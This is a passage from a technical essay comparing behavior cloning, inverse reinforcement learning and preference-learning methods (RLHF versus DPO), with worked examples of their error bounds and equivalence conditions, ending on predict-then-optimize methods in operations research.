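Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning often doesn't need this help. Their clone minimises the *log loss*, which means that it maximises the probability it gives to the expert's actions, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Suppose the expert never acts at random, the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, and the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's. After n demonstrations, with probability at least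 1 − δ,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is the expected total reward. The older bound also had a factor of H, the number of steps. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14% of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. The clone and the expert are in the same states until the clone first departs from what the expert would do, so the chance that a run contains a departure is the same whichever of them is acting. A run with a departure loses at most R. A given error rate per step does the most damage when no run contains more than one error, because more runs then go wrong. Training on the log loss prevents this by limiting the share of runs that contain any error. Ross and Bagnell's calculation still holds if we know only the clone's error rate per step.

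The result depends on its conditions:

- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If it has separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with H and the dependence on length comes back.
- If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the length, though no longer with its square.
- If the expert acts at random, the loss may shrink only as 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H². Foster and colleagues prove that having the expert on call doesn't remove this difficulty in general.
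- If the set of policies doesn't include the expert's, the factor of H can return.

In experiments, Foster and colleagues gave each clone the same network architecture as its expert, so that the clone could represent the expert's policy. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the loss didn't increase noticeably with the length of the task. The loss did increase when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex expert.

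*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that clones did worse on longer tasks when the learner could not observe the full state. Foster and colleagues had found little such effect when the clone could represent the expert, so the paper suggests that a mismatch between the expert and the available policies may be a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data.

Robots raise a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A clone that has to output a steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly, so counting runs without a departure is no use. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in continuous control, changing the learning procedure can't rule out errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. (This is a worst case.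 Foster and colleagues' walking figure had continuous actions too.)

Roboticists often use *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Its benefit seems to come from predicting the expert's actions from past states, rather than from leaving fewer decisions to get wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares it with a policy that still decides at every step but bases each action on an earlier state. That policy reduces compounding error by the same amount.

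Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage here if the learner knows the dynamics or can practise without the expert. Foster and colleagues point to earlier work in which such learners depend less on the length of the task. A planner with a reward function can work out how to recover from a state that no demonstration covers.

### When the two methods coincide

On the original task, the choice between copying and inferring a reward can matter less than it seems. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider policies that choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is an action's long-run value and τ sets the amount of randomness. Every reward function r then has exactly one best policy, p_r. They prove that, with unlimited data,

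reward-learning loss of r = τ × log loss of p_r

The reward-learning loss is how much more the best policy would score than the expert if r were the true reward, where both scores include a bonus for randomness. So inferring a reward from a set of candidates gives the same policy as cloning, if cloning is restricted to policies that are best for one of those candidates. With limited data, this still holds if actions have deterministic outcomes, but otherwise chance in the recorded outcomes makes the two losses differ. Conversely, cloning from any set of policies p is equivalent to reward learning with the candidate rewards τ log p.

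On this account, estimating a reward adds no error in itself, and its effect on the original task depends on which policies it rules out. Assuming that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of a few known features saves data when true, because it excludes many wrong policies, but it may exclude the right one when false. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that, with rewards of this form, the gap between the learned policy and the best available one shrinks as 1/n. Earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning gave only 1/√n, which had made the method look worse than behavioral cloning.

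A learner can sometimes act well even when it can neither copy the expert nor recover the reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) considers questions with many correct answers, of which the demonstrator gives one. Learning how often the demonstrator gives each answer may be impossible, and demonstrations alone don't determine the reward. The learner can still find a good policy if it knows a suitable class of functions that contains the reward. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the learner uses the candidate rewards to detect differences between itself and the demonstrator, and never has to decide which candidate is correct.

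### Taking a learned reward to a new environment

The case for learning a reward function is therefore strongest when the environment changes, but a reward that explains the demonstrations won't necessarily transfer. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes one way it can fail. For any function Φ, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. The learned reward may attach this bonus to an action because of where the action led during the demonstrations. The bonus then misleads the agent once the action leads elsewhere. In some cases the learned function only rewards doing what the expert did, so it is effectively a policy.

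Fu and colleagues solve this by making the learned reward depend only on the state. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics link the states closely enough, the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant. Their algorithm trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner to make the two harder to tell apart. One part of the classifier learns the misleading bonus, and another part becomes the reward.

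They tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. They shrank and disabled its two front legs, then trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, averaging a score of 130.3 over five runs. A policy from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method that copies behaviour without recovering a reward, had been close to optimal on the intact ant but scored −58.8 on the disabled one. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward captured enough of the task to get the disabled ant moving but produced less than half the score.

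The GAIL policy wasn't trained with the disabled legs, which accounts for some of the difference. But training on the disabled ant wasn't enough by itself, since policies that did so with rewards from an older inverse reinforcement learning method scored about −44. In a second test, Fu and colleagues moved the opening in a maze wall from one side to the other, and only the state-only version of their algorithm consistently reached the goal.

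Learning a reward helped little when nothing changed between training and testing. Fu and colleagues found negligible differences between GAIL and their own algorithm with an unrestricted reward. The state-only restriction cut the score on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from 1,839.8 to 891.9, possibly because the true reward includes a penalty for forceful actions, which a function of the state alone can't represent properly.

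Another way to get a transferable reward is to watch the expert in more than one environment, as Piot and colleagues suggested in 2013. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to resolve the ambiguity left by a single set. For example, a driver seen only on dry roads has revealed little about how much speed she would give up to avoid a skid.

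Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. It first goes through all the environments in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the choice. It then asks for demonstrations where they would add the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain and affect decisions. The largest loss in any of the environments then falls roughly as 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. This guarantee assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. In environments outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner gets.

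### Learned rewards that fail a new policy

Some learned rewards fail even when the environment stays the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze reward models that had successfully trained one policy and used them to train a new policy from scratch. They had trained the reward models on comparisons between short clips of behaviour, not on demonstrations, and used the true reward to generate the preferences.

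In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 but varied how long the original policy trained while the reward model was learning. More training made the original policy better but the new policies worse. They suggest that a skilled policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the clumsy movements a new policy starts with and gives it poor guidance on how to improve.

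A simpler example, a grid with two rooms where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one, shows how this can happen. The original policy rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data about the outer room and mistakenly gave some cells there very high scores. The original policy still did well, but many of the new policies ended up with almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed these failures but barely changed how the original policy did, so testing only that policy would not have revealed the problem. In another small grid, new policies did as well as the original ones or slightly better.

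McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward function works only for the policy trained alongside it is a way of learning policies. They accept that this may be all a developer needs if the policy will stay in its training environment. They also cite work by Ni and colleagues on learning rewards from demonstrations, in which newly trained policies matched the expert.

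## How is a policy trained on comparisons without a separate reward model?

McKinney and colleagues trained their reward models on comparisons. Developers who use RLHF do the same with people's choices between two answers to a prompt. DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss is derived from the same mathematics as RLHF, and the derivation shows how much of a reward function the policy learns.

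### RLHF step by step

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. This model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people say which they prefer. The same model later serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

Next, the developers fit a reward model r. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂, given the prompt x, is

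P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. This is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options. If the rewards are equal, people split evenly. A difference of 1 means that 73% choose the better answer, and a difference of 3 means that 95% do. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of

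−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the other one.

Finally, the developers train a policy π to maximise

E [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is an average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours answers that the reference rarely gives. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty and is unrelated to the β of Boltzmann rationality. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

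Text consists of discrete words, so developers can't improve the policy by differentiating this objective directly. Instead, they use reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), developers also use the reward model to train a value function, which predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This process requires several large networks and a lot of generated text, and training can be unstable.

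### The best policy in closed form

There is a formula for the policy that maximises this objective. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

Define a new policy by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

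If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The better one has a reward of 1 and the worse one a reward of 0, but the reference policy gives the worse one 80% of the time.

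| Answer | Reference | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better (reward 1) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Worse (reward 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

At β = 1, the better answer has a weight of 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 and the worse one has a weight of 0.8, so the better answer's probability is 0.54/1.34 ≈ 0.40. At β = 0.5, the better answer's weight is 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48.

With the stronger penalty, the best policy still gives the worse answer most of the time. Always giving the better answer would get the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.61. Giving each answer half the time scores 0.277, and the best policy scores 0.295. The best policy gives the better answer more than half the time only if β is below about 0.72.

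### How the reward model drops out

The formula doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary by itself, because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and a language model can produce far too many to add up. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by using the formula backwards. Instead of calculating the best policy from a reward, they expressed the reward through the policy that is best for it, as in the rearranged equation above. The difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt is then

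r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) )

The term β log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference. A policy therefore predicts how often people will prefer one answer to another, and we can train it to predict the choices they made. The DPO loss is the average over comparisons of

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

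The developer trains the policy with the loss for training a reward model, but replaces the reward r with the implicit reward r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The developer can calculate this loss from the probabilities that the policy π and the reference π_ref give to the two answers in each comparison, without generating new text during training.

Each training step makes y_w more likely and y_l less likely, with a weight of σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)). At the start the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has a weight of one half. The weight rises towards 1 for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly and falls towards 0 for pairs that it confidently ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

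"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" compares DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at any given divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO used the true reward instead of a learned one. Since both methods have the same objective, PPO must have fallen short of the best policy. In a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

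### What a DPO policy knows about rewards

DPO avoids a separate reward model, but it still fits a reward function. In the example, the best policy at β = 1 has implicit rewards of log(0.405/0.2) ≈ 0.705 for the better answer and log(0.595/0.8) ≈ −0.295 for the worse one. The true rewards were 1 and 0. Both implicit rewards are too low by the same amount, β log Z ≈ 0.295, so the difference between them is still 1.

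Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy π_ref gives every answer some probability, writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward could explain. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a term f(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Under the same condition on π_ref, each family of equivalent functions contains exactly one that can be written as β log(π/π_ref).

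The missing term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it can't affect which answer is best. It would matter to a system that had to choose which of two users' questions to work on. A separate reward model can't learn the term from these comparisons either, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt.

Apart from that term, a DPO policy contains more information about rewards than a policy that always takes the best action. The best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability that depends on the size of its reward, so anyone who has the policy, the reference and β can calculate the differences between rewards. For the same reason, finding this policy requires more than a correct ranking of the answers. If the better answer's reward in the example were 2 instead of 1, the ranking would be the same, but the best policy at β = 1 would give that answer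 a probability of 0.65.

### When both methods reach the same policy

The derivation concerns ideal policies, whereas actual training searches a limited class of networks and uses a finite number of comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO still arrive at the same policy under certain assumptions:

- The reward model and the policy come from matching classes. Each reward function that the reward model can represent is the log-probability that some available policy gives to answers, and the other way round.
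- Both methods find the exact optimum of their objectives, and that optimum is unique. (Uniqueness is only for convenience. Without it, the two sets of optima coincide.)
- β is 1.
- The policy class is realizable, in the sense that it contains the policies that fit the comparisons best among all possible policies, both with and without the reference in the loss.

In the proof, both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the reward model and the policy's implicit reward give the same scores. Reinforcement learning then optimises a policy for those scores, and the best one is the policy DPO has already found. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result about demonstrations relied on a similar correspondence between rewards and policies.

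The theorem doesn't require many comparisons or good coverage. If the labels are few or misleading, both methods go wrong in the same way. But the theorem's assumptions about training are strong, and in experiments by Swamy and colleagues, a two-stage method did better even when the networks nearly matched.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, study the case of unlimited data, where the comparisons show exactly how often people prefer each answer in every pair. They judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. If the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the best policy, training reaches that policy with or without a separate reward model. If neither class contains its target but the two classes match, the two methods still do equally well.

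The equivalence can fail when only one of the classes is too weak. If it is the policy class, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it can learn the true reward and then look for the best available policy. DPO picks the available policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which may not be the best one. If the reward class is too weak, DPO does at least as well, because RLHF passes the reward model's errors on to the policy. Developers don't always use matching networks, and Shi and colleagues mention a system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

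### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

A different objection comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the two methods have the same objective only if the best policy under RLHF gives each preferred answer a higher probability than the answer it beat. This amounts to

log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) > −( r*(y_w) − r*(y_l) ) / β

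where r* is the true reward. If the reference favours the worse answer too strongly, the condition fails. RLHF then settles on π*, they say, while DPO only tries to increase the policy's advantage over the reference.

In the two-answer example, the left side is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. The right side is −2 at β = 0.5 and −1 at β = 1, so the theorem implies that the methods agree at β = 0.5 and differ at β = 1.

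DPO and RLHF don't diverge when a large number of people compare the two answers. Suppose 73% of them choose the better answer, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The average DPO loss is then lowest when the better answer's implicit reward is exactly 1 higher than the other's. At β = 1, the policy with that difference gives the better answer a probability of 0.40, and it is also the best policy under RLHF. Shi and colleagues' result for unlimited data also doesn't require the reference policy to rank the answers in any particular way.

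The discrepancy comes from how the proof counts the data. Yang and colleagues take the best policy under RLHF, shift it slightly towards y_w, and show that the DPO loss falls. This is true if y_w wins every comparison of the two answers in the data. But this step doesn't depend on the violated condition, so the same shift also lowers the loss at β = 0.5.

A reward model trained on one-sided data has the same problem. Its loss keeps falling as it moves the two scores further apart, and as the gap grows, the best policy for those scores approaches one that always gives the better answer. The proof in effect compares DPO trained on labels with RLHF that is given the true reward. If both methods are trained on the same ten labels, seven of which favour the better answer, both estimate a reward difference of log(7/3) ≈ 0.85 and give the better answer a probability of 0.37 at β = 1.

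Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that DPO's algebra holds whether or not their condition does. They also acknowledge that RLHF produces a policy that favors the worse answer when the condition fails, which they call the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. DPO makes the same trade-off. With either method, a developer who dislikes the result can lower β or start from a better reference model.

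Finite data can also cause problems. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that for almost any set of comparisons, the DPO loss falls further as the policy moves away from the reference, even on prompts where the reference was already ideal. They prove that DPO can't improve the policy on prompts the reference handles badly without making it worse on prompts the reference handles ideally. Part of this again comes from the objective that DPO shares with RLHF. Suppose the ideal is to give each answer as often as people prefer it, and people prefer one answer 73% of the time. A reference that gives that answer 73% of the time is already ideal, but under either method the best policy at β = 1 would give it 88% of the time.

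However, the two methods differ in how they treat answers outside the compared pairs. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers that people compared. A policy that gives the pair probabilities of 0.004 and 0.006 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.4 and 0.6, although the first policy puts 99% of its probability on answers that nobody has judged. RLHF calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so it penalises the first policy if the reference policy rarely gives those answers.

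Yang and colleagues also worry that DPO may stall while the policy still favours the worse answer, because a comparison's weight in training, and so its gradient, shrinks as the policy improves on the reference. They measured log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) for the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a standard deviation of about 47. Suppose the reference favours the worse answer by that much, and β is 0.1, as in their measurement. When the policy gives both answers equal probability, the comparison's weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.01. But that policy also predicts that 99% of people prefer y_w. Unless people are that close to unanimous, the best policy under RLHF still favours the worse answer too. Weak gradients are a bigger concern for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, because training may end before the policy has shifted far enough towards the better answer.

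In the same measurement, 45.5% of the pairs violated the condition. I wouldn't read this as the share of cases in which the model has bad preferences. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, whatever its quality. The average reward difference was also only about 0.02. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference that small means people would choose the preferred answer barely more than half the time, so the rewards may well have been on another scale.

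Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss to push the policy harder towards preferred answers. To test it, they spoiled the reference model by training it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the rest for DPO or CPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational questions, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 15% to 17%, and CPO's was 24% to 28%. So a bad reference hurts DPO, and a margin helps. They didn't run RLHF from the same spoiled references, so the experiment can't show whether RLHF would have done better.

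### The reward model after training

In RLHF, developers usually use the reward model only during training, when it influences the policy's probabilities. The deployed policy answers prompts without calculating reward scores, as a DPO policy does.

*Best-of-N sampling* keeps the reward model and uses it to score N answers drawn from a policy, then returns the answer with the highest score. In the two-answer example, N draws from the reference include the better answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^N. This probability is 59% for four draws. For five it is 67%, which is higher than the best policy achieves at β = 0.5. The method requires no reinforcement learning, and developers can replace the reward model without retraining the policy.

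The drawback of best-of-N sampling is that the model must write N answers to every question. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the benefit levelled off at about 128 answers per question, and DPO did about as well or better with a single answer. A DPO policy can also score answers for best-of-N sampling, since its implicit reward ranks answers to the same prompt, but calculating the scores requires keeping the reference policy.

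Best-of-N sampling needs only a correct ranking of the answers it draws. If the reward difference in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, five draws would still return the better answer 67% of the time, whereas the best policy at β = 0.5 would return it 20.3% of the time.

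## When does fitting a reward model first save data, and when does it add error?

When the reward and policy classes don't match, RLHF and DPO can differ in how many comparisons they need and in how good a policy they learn when comparisons are plentiful.

### How the number of features matters

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) derives error bounds for a simplified setting. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features of the prompt and the answer. The policy is *log-linear*, meaning the probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ(x, y) is a vector of d_P features and θ is the vector of their weights. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and each method finds the exact optimum for its n comparisons.

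Nika and colleagues measure how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy there is, ignoring the KL penalty. If the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the best policy under the penalty, the losses are of the order of

RLHF: √(d_R/n) + β · KL

DPO: d_P/(βn) + β · KL

The first term is the estimation error. The second arises because both methods optimise reward minus a penalty but are judged on reward alone. KL is the divergence of the best policy from the reference. Both formulas omit constants, as well as factors that become large when the comparisons contain little information about some feature.

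RLHF's estimation error doesn't depend on β here, so a developer could in theory remove the second term by making β tiny. With DPO, lowering β raises the estimation error, so the best compromise is a β of about √(d_P/n), which makes the estimation error √(d_P/n) too.

Suppose the reward has 100 features, the policy has 10,000, and there are 100,000 comparisons. RLHF's estimation error is about √(100/100,000) ≈ 0.03. For DPO, the best β is about 0.32, and the estimation error is 10,000/(0.32 × 100,000) ≈ 0.32, or about a third of the range of rewards. DPO would need 10 million comparisons to reach 0.03. If the policy had only 100 features, the estimation errors would be the same.

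The bounds also seem to favour DPO when β is fixed and d_R equals d_P. DPO's estimation error then shrinks as 1/n and RLHF's only as 1/√n, so Nika and colleagues suggest that DPO does better with large samples. This difference seems to come from the proofs rather than the methods. If the reward, the policy and the reference all use the same features, RLHF and DPO fit the same weights to the same comparisons and return the same policy, so any guarantee for one holds for the other. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in the number of comparisons needed in this case. This argument doesn't affect the part of the result that depends on the gap between d_R and d_P.

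The size of that gap depends on the task. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's log-probabilities equal the reference policy's plus r/β, up to a constant, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A log-linear policy can represent this if its features cover those of both the reward and the reference. When a whole answer counts as a single action, the policy may need no more features than the reward has.

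When actions lead to further actions, the policy usually has to capture more than the reward does. The reward in chess can depend only on whether the player has won, but a policy has to tell good moves from bad ones in the middle of the game. Nika and colleagues extend their bounds to tasks of many steps in which each action has a definite result, such as writing text, where adding a given word to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence. They expect RLHF to do better on these tasks when the reward is simple.

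### When one class is too weak

More data can't remove the error caused by a model class that doesn't contain its target. Shi and colleagues construct an example with two good answers and one bad one, where the bad answer's features are the average of the good answers' features. A similar case is a car approaching a fallen tree, where swerving left or right earns a reward of 1 and going straight earns 0. The reference policy chooses each option a third of the time, β is 0.1, and comparisons are unlimited.

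Let s be the steering direction, with −1 for left, 0 for straight on and 1 for right. A weak reward model can only give scores proportional to s, so the score for straight on is always halfway between the other two. A weak policy has probabilities proportional to exp(θs) for some θ, so it can make left or right more likely than straight on, but not both. The table gives the value (true reward minus the KL penalty) of the policy each method finds.

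| Model classes | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and policy both unrestricted | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Weak policy, unrestricted reward model | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Weak reward model, unrestricted policy | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both weak in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a weak policy, DPO chooses the θ that best predicts what people prefer. People split evenly between left and right, and 73% prefer either swerve to going straight. A positive θ would correctly predict that people prefer right to straight, but it would also wrongly predict that they prefer straight to left. The best fit is θ = 0, so the policy stays at the reference and hits the tree one time in three.

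RLHF first learns the correct rewards, then finds the θ that earns the most reward, which is about 10 or −10. With either value, the car nearly always swerves the same way and hits the tree about once in 22,000 trips. This policy predicts people's choices very badly, because it implies a strong preference between left and right that nobody has. But that error only increases the KL penalty, whereas DPO's compromise causes many crashes.

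When the reward model is weak instead, DPO does better than RLHF. The best-fitting reward is zero for every option, so RLHF has nothing to optimise and keeps the reference policy. DPO's unrestricted policy can favour both swerves at once.

If the policy class and the reward class are both too weak and they don't match, either RLHF or DPO can do better. Shi and colleagues give a case in which the policy class is weak as before and the reward class contains a single function. In the car example, this function scores one swerve at 0.1, going straight on at 0 and the other swerve at −0.1. It fits the comparisons worse than a flat reward does, since it ranks one good option below the bad one. But it makes RLHF favour one swerve, which reduces the chance of hitting the tree from 33% to 24% and raises the value to 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO. DPO does better if we start from the third row of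 the table and remove only the exact best policy from the policy class, because it can still get as close to 0.96 as we like.

A reward model that predicts preferences better doesn't always produce a better policy. Shi and colleagues show that, when the policy class is rich enough to follow the reward model, the error that matters is the squared error in reward differences between answers the resulting policy would give. Standard training minimises a different error, measured on the answers in the data.

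One response is *online* DPO, which collects new comparisons of the policy's own answers during training. It can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO if the reward and policy classes are weak in the same way, but it doesn't reliably fix a weak policy that DPO has trained badly. In a variant of the three-answer example, Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO ends up at the reference policy again, even with sampling designed to make its training resemble RLHF's.

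They also tested the cases on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using prompts from a safety data set and an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF with the true reward beat online DPO when the policy was weak. Online DPO won when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was weak too. These results agree with the theory, though the experiments were small and used only three random seeds.

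### A simple reward can need a complicated policy

In the car example, somebody chose the restrictions by hand. Language models write one word at a time, which is a built-in reason for the policy to be harder to learn than the reward.

Consider answers of two words, a and then b, and suppose the reward is r(a) for the first word plus r(a, b) for the second. The best policy chooses the first word with probability proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(q(a)/β), where

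q(a) = r(a) + β log E [ exp( r(a, b)/β ) ]

and E is the average over the second words that the reference policy would write after a. The first word's probability therefore has to reflect what is likely to come next as well as the word's own reward.

For example, suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it ends politely and 0 otherwise. Under the reference policy, answers that start with "Thanks" end politely 80% of the time, and answers that start with "Well" do so 20% of the time. Neither opening earns any reward, but at β = 1, q is log(0.8e + 0.2) ≈ 0.86 for "Thanks" and log(0.2e + 0.8) ≈ 0.30 for "Well", so the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of "Thanks" over "Well" by about 1.8. A reward model only has to learn which endings are polite, while a policy also has to learn how the reference policy tends to continue after every possible opening.

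This affects how much data is needed if the reward is *sparse*, meaning that only k of the d features have any weight. A learner that knows the reward is sparse can look for a few important features instead of estimating all d weights. DPO can't use this shortcut for the first word. The extra term in q depends on the reference policy and generally gives weight to all the features, so the weights DPO has to learn aren't sparse.

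Shi and colleagues prove that this can make a large difference. In their two-word task, the weights for the second word are known, and the learner has to find those for the first. They measure the average squared error in the reward differences between the compared answers:

- A reward model restricted to k non-zero weights has an error of order k log d / n.
- DPO's error is of order d/n, and no way of estimating its weights can do better once n is at least about d².

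With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, and a million comparisons, k log d / n is about 0.00007 and d/n is 0.001, so the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

However, finding the best set of 10 features out of 1,000 may mean searching through more than 10²³ combinations. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but they prove only that its error is at most of order √(k log d / n). In the example, that bound is 0.008, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The practical method's bound is better than DPO's only below about 14,000 comparisons, and they haven't proved that DPO must do badly with so few. The practical method may well do better than its bound, but the proof doesn't show that it beats DPO.

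Real rewards may also be less sparse than in the example. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that a good reward model built on frozen features can have 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights nonzero. With 1,000 features, k log d would then be between 290 and 520, so the saving would be a factor of 2 to 3.5 instead of 14.

In a second experiment with GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. The explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. The theory would predict this, but the experiment doesn't show that sparsity was the cause.

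### Predicting costs or training for the decision

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like deliveries and stock levels, have a similar debate. A delivery company might predict the travel time on every road from the weather and the time of day, and then compute the fastest route. The usual approach, *estimate-then-optimise*, trains the prediction model to be accurate. The alternative is to train it so that the routes computed from its predictions are fast.

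*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) proposes a loss function for the second approach. The loss is the true cost of the decision that the prediction leads to, minus the cost of the best decision, so its average is the regret. A wrong travel time on a road that no sensible route uses adds nothing to this loss. But the loss is hard to minimise, because a small change in the predictions usually leaves the route the same and occasionally switches it to a different one. The paper therefore derives a smoother substitute called SPO+.

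In experiments on shortest paths, the advantage of SPO+ over standard training generally grew as the prediction model became less suited to the true travel times. A linear model trained with SPO+ even beat a random forest, a much more flexible method, when the true relationship was highly nonlinear. The linear model still mispredicted travel times, but its errors did little harm to the choice of route.

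That seems to support Vapnik's advice against estimating values when the goal is to act well. But Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, found that estimate-then-optimise can learn much faster when the class of prediction models contains the true one.

Their simplest example amounts to a choice between two options, say a bridge and a ferry. The bridge costs x − θ more than the ferry on average, where x is a traffic reading between −1 and 1 and θ is unknown. The driver should take the bridge when x is below θ. After each trip, the driver observes the extra cost with some noise.

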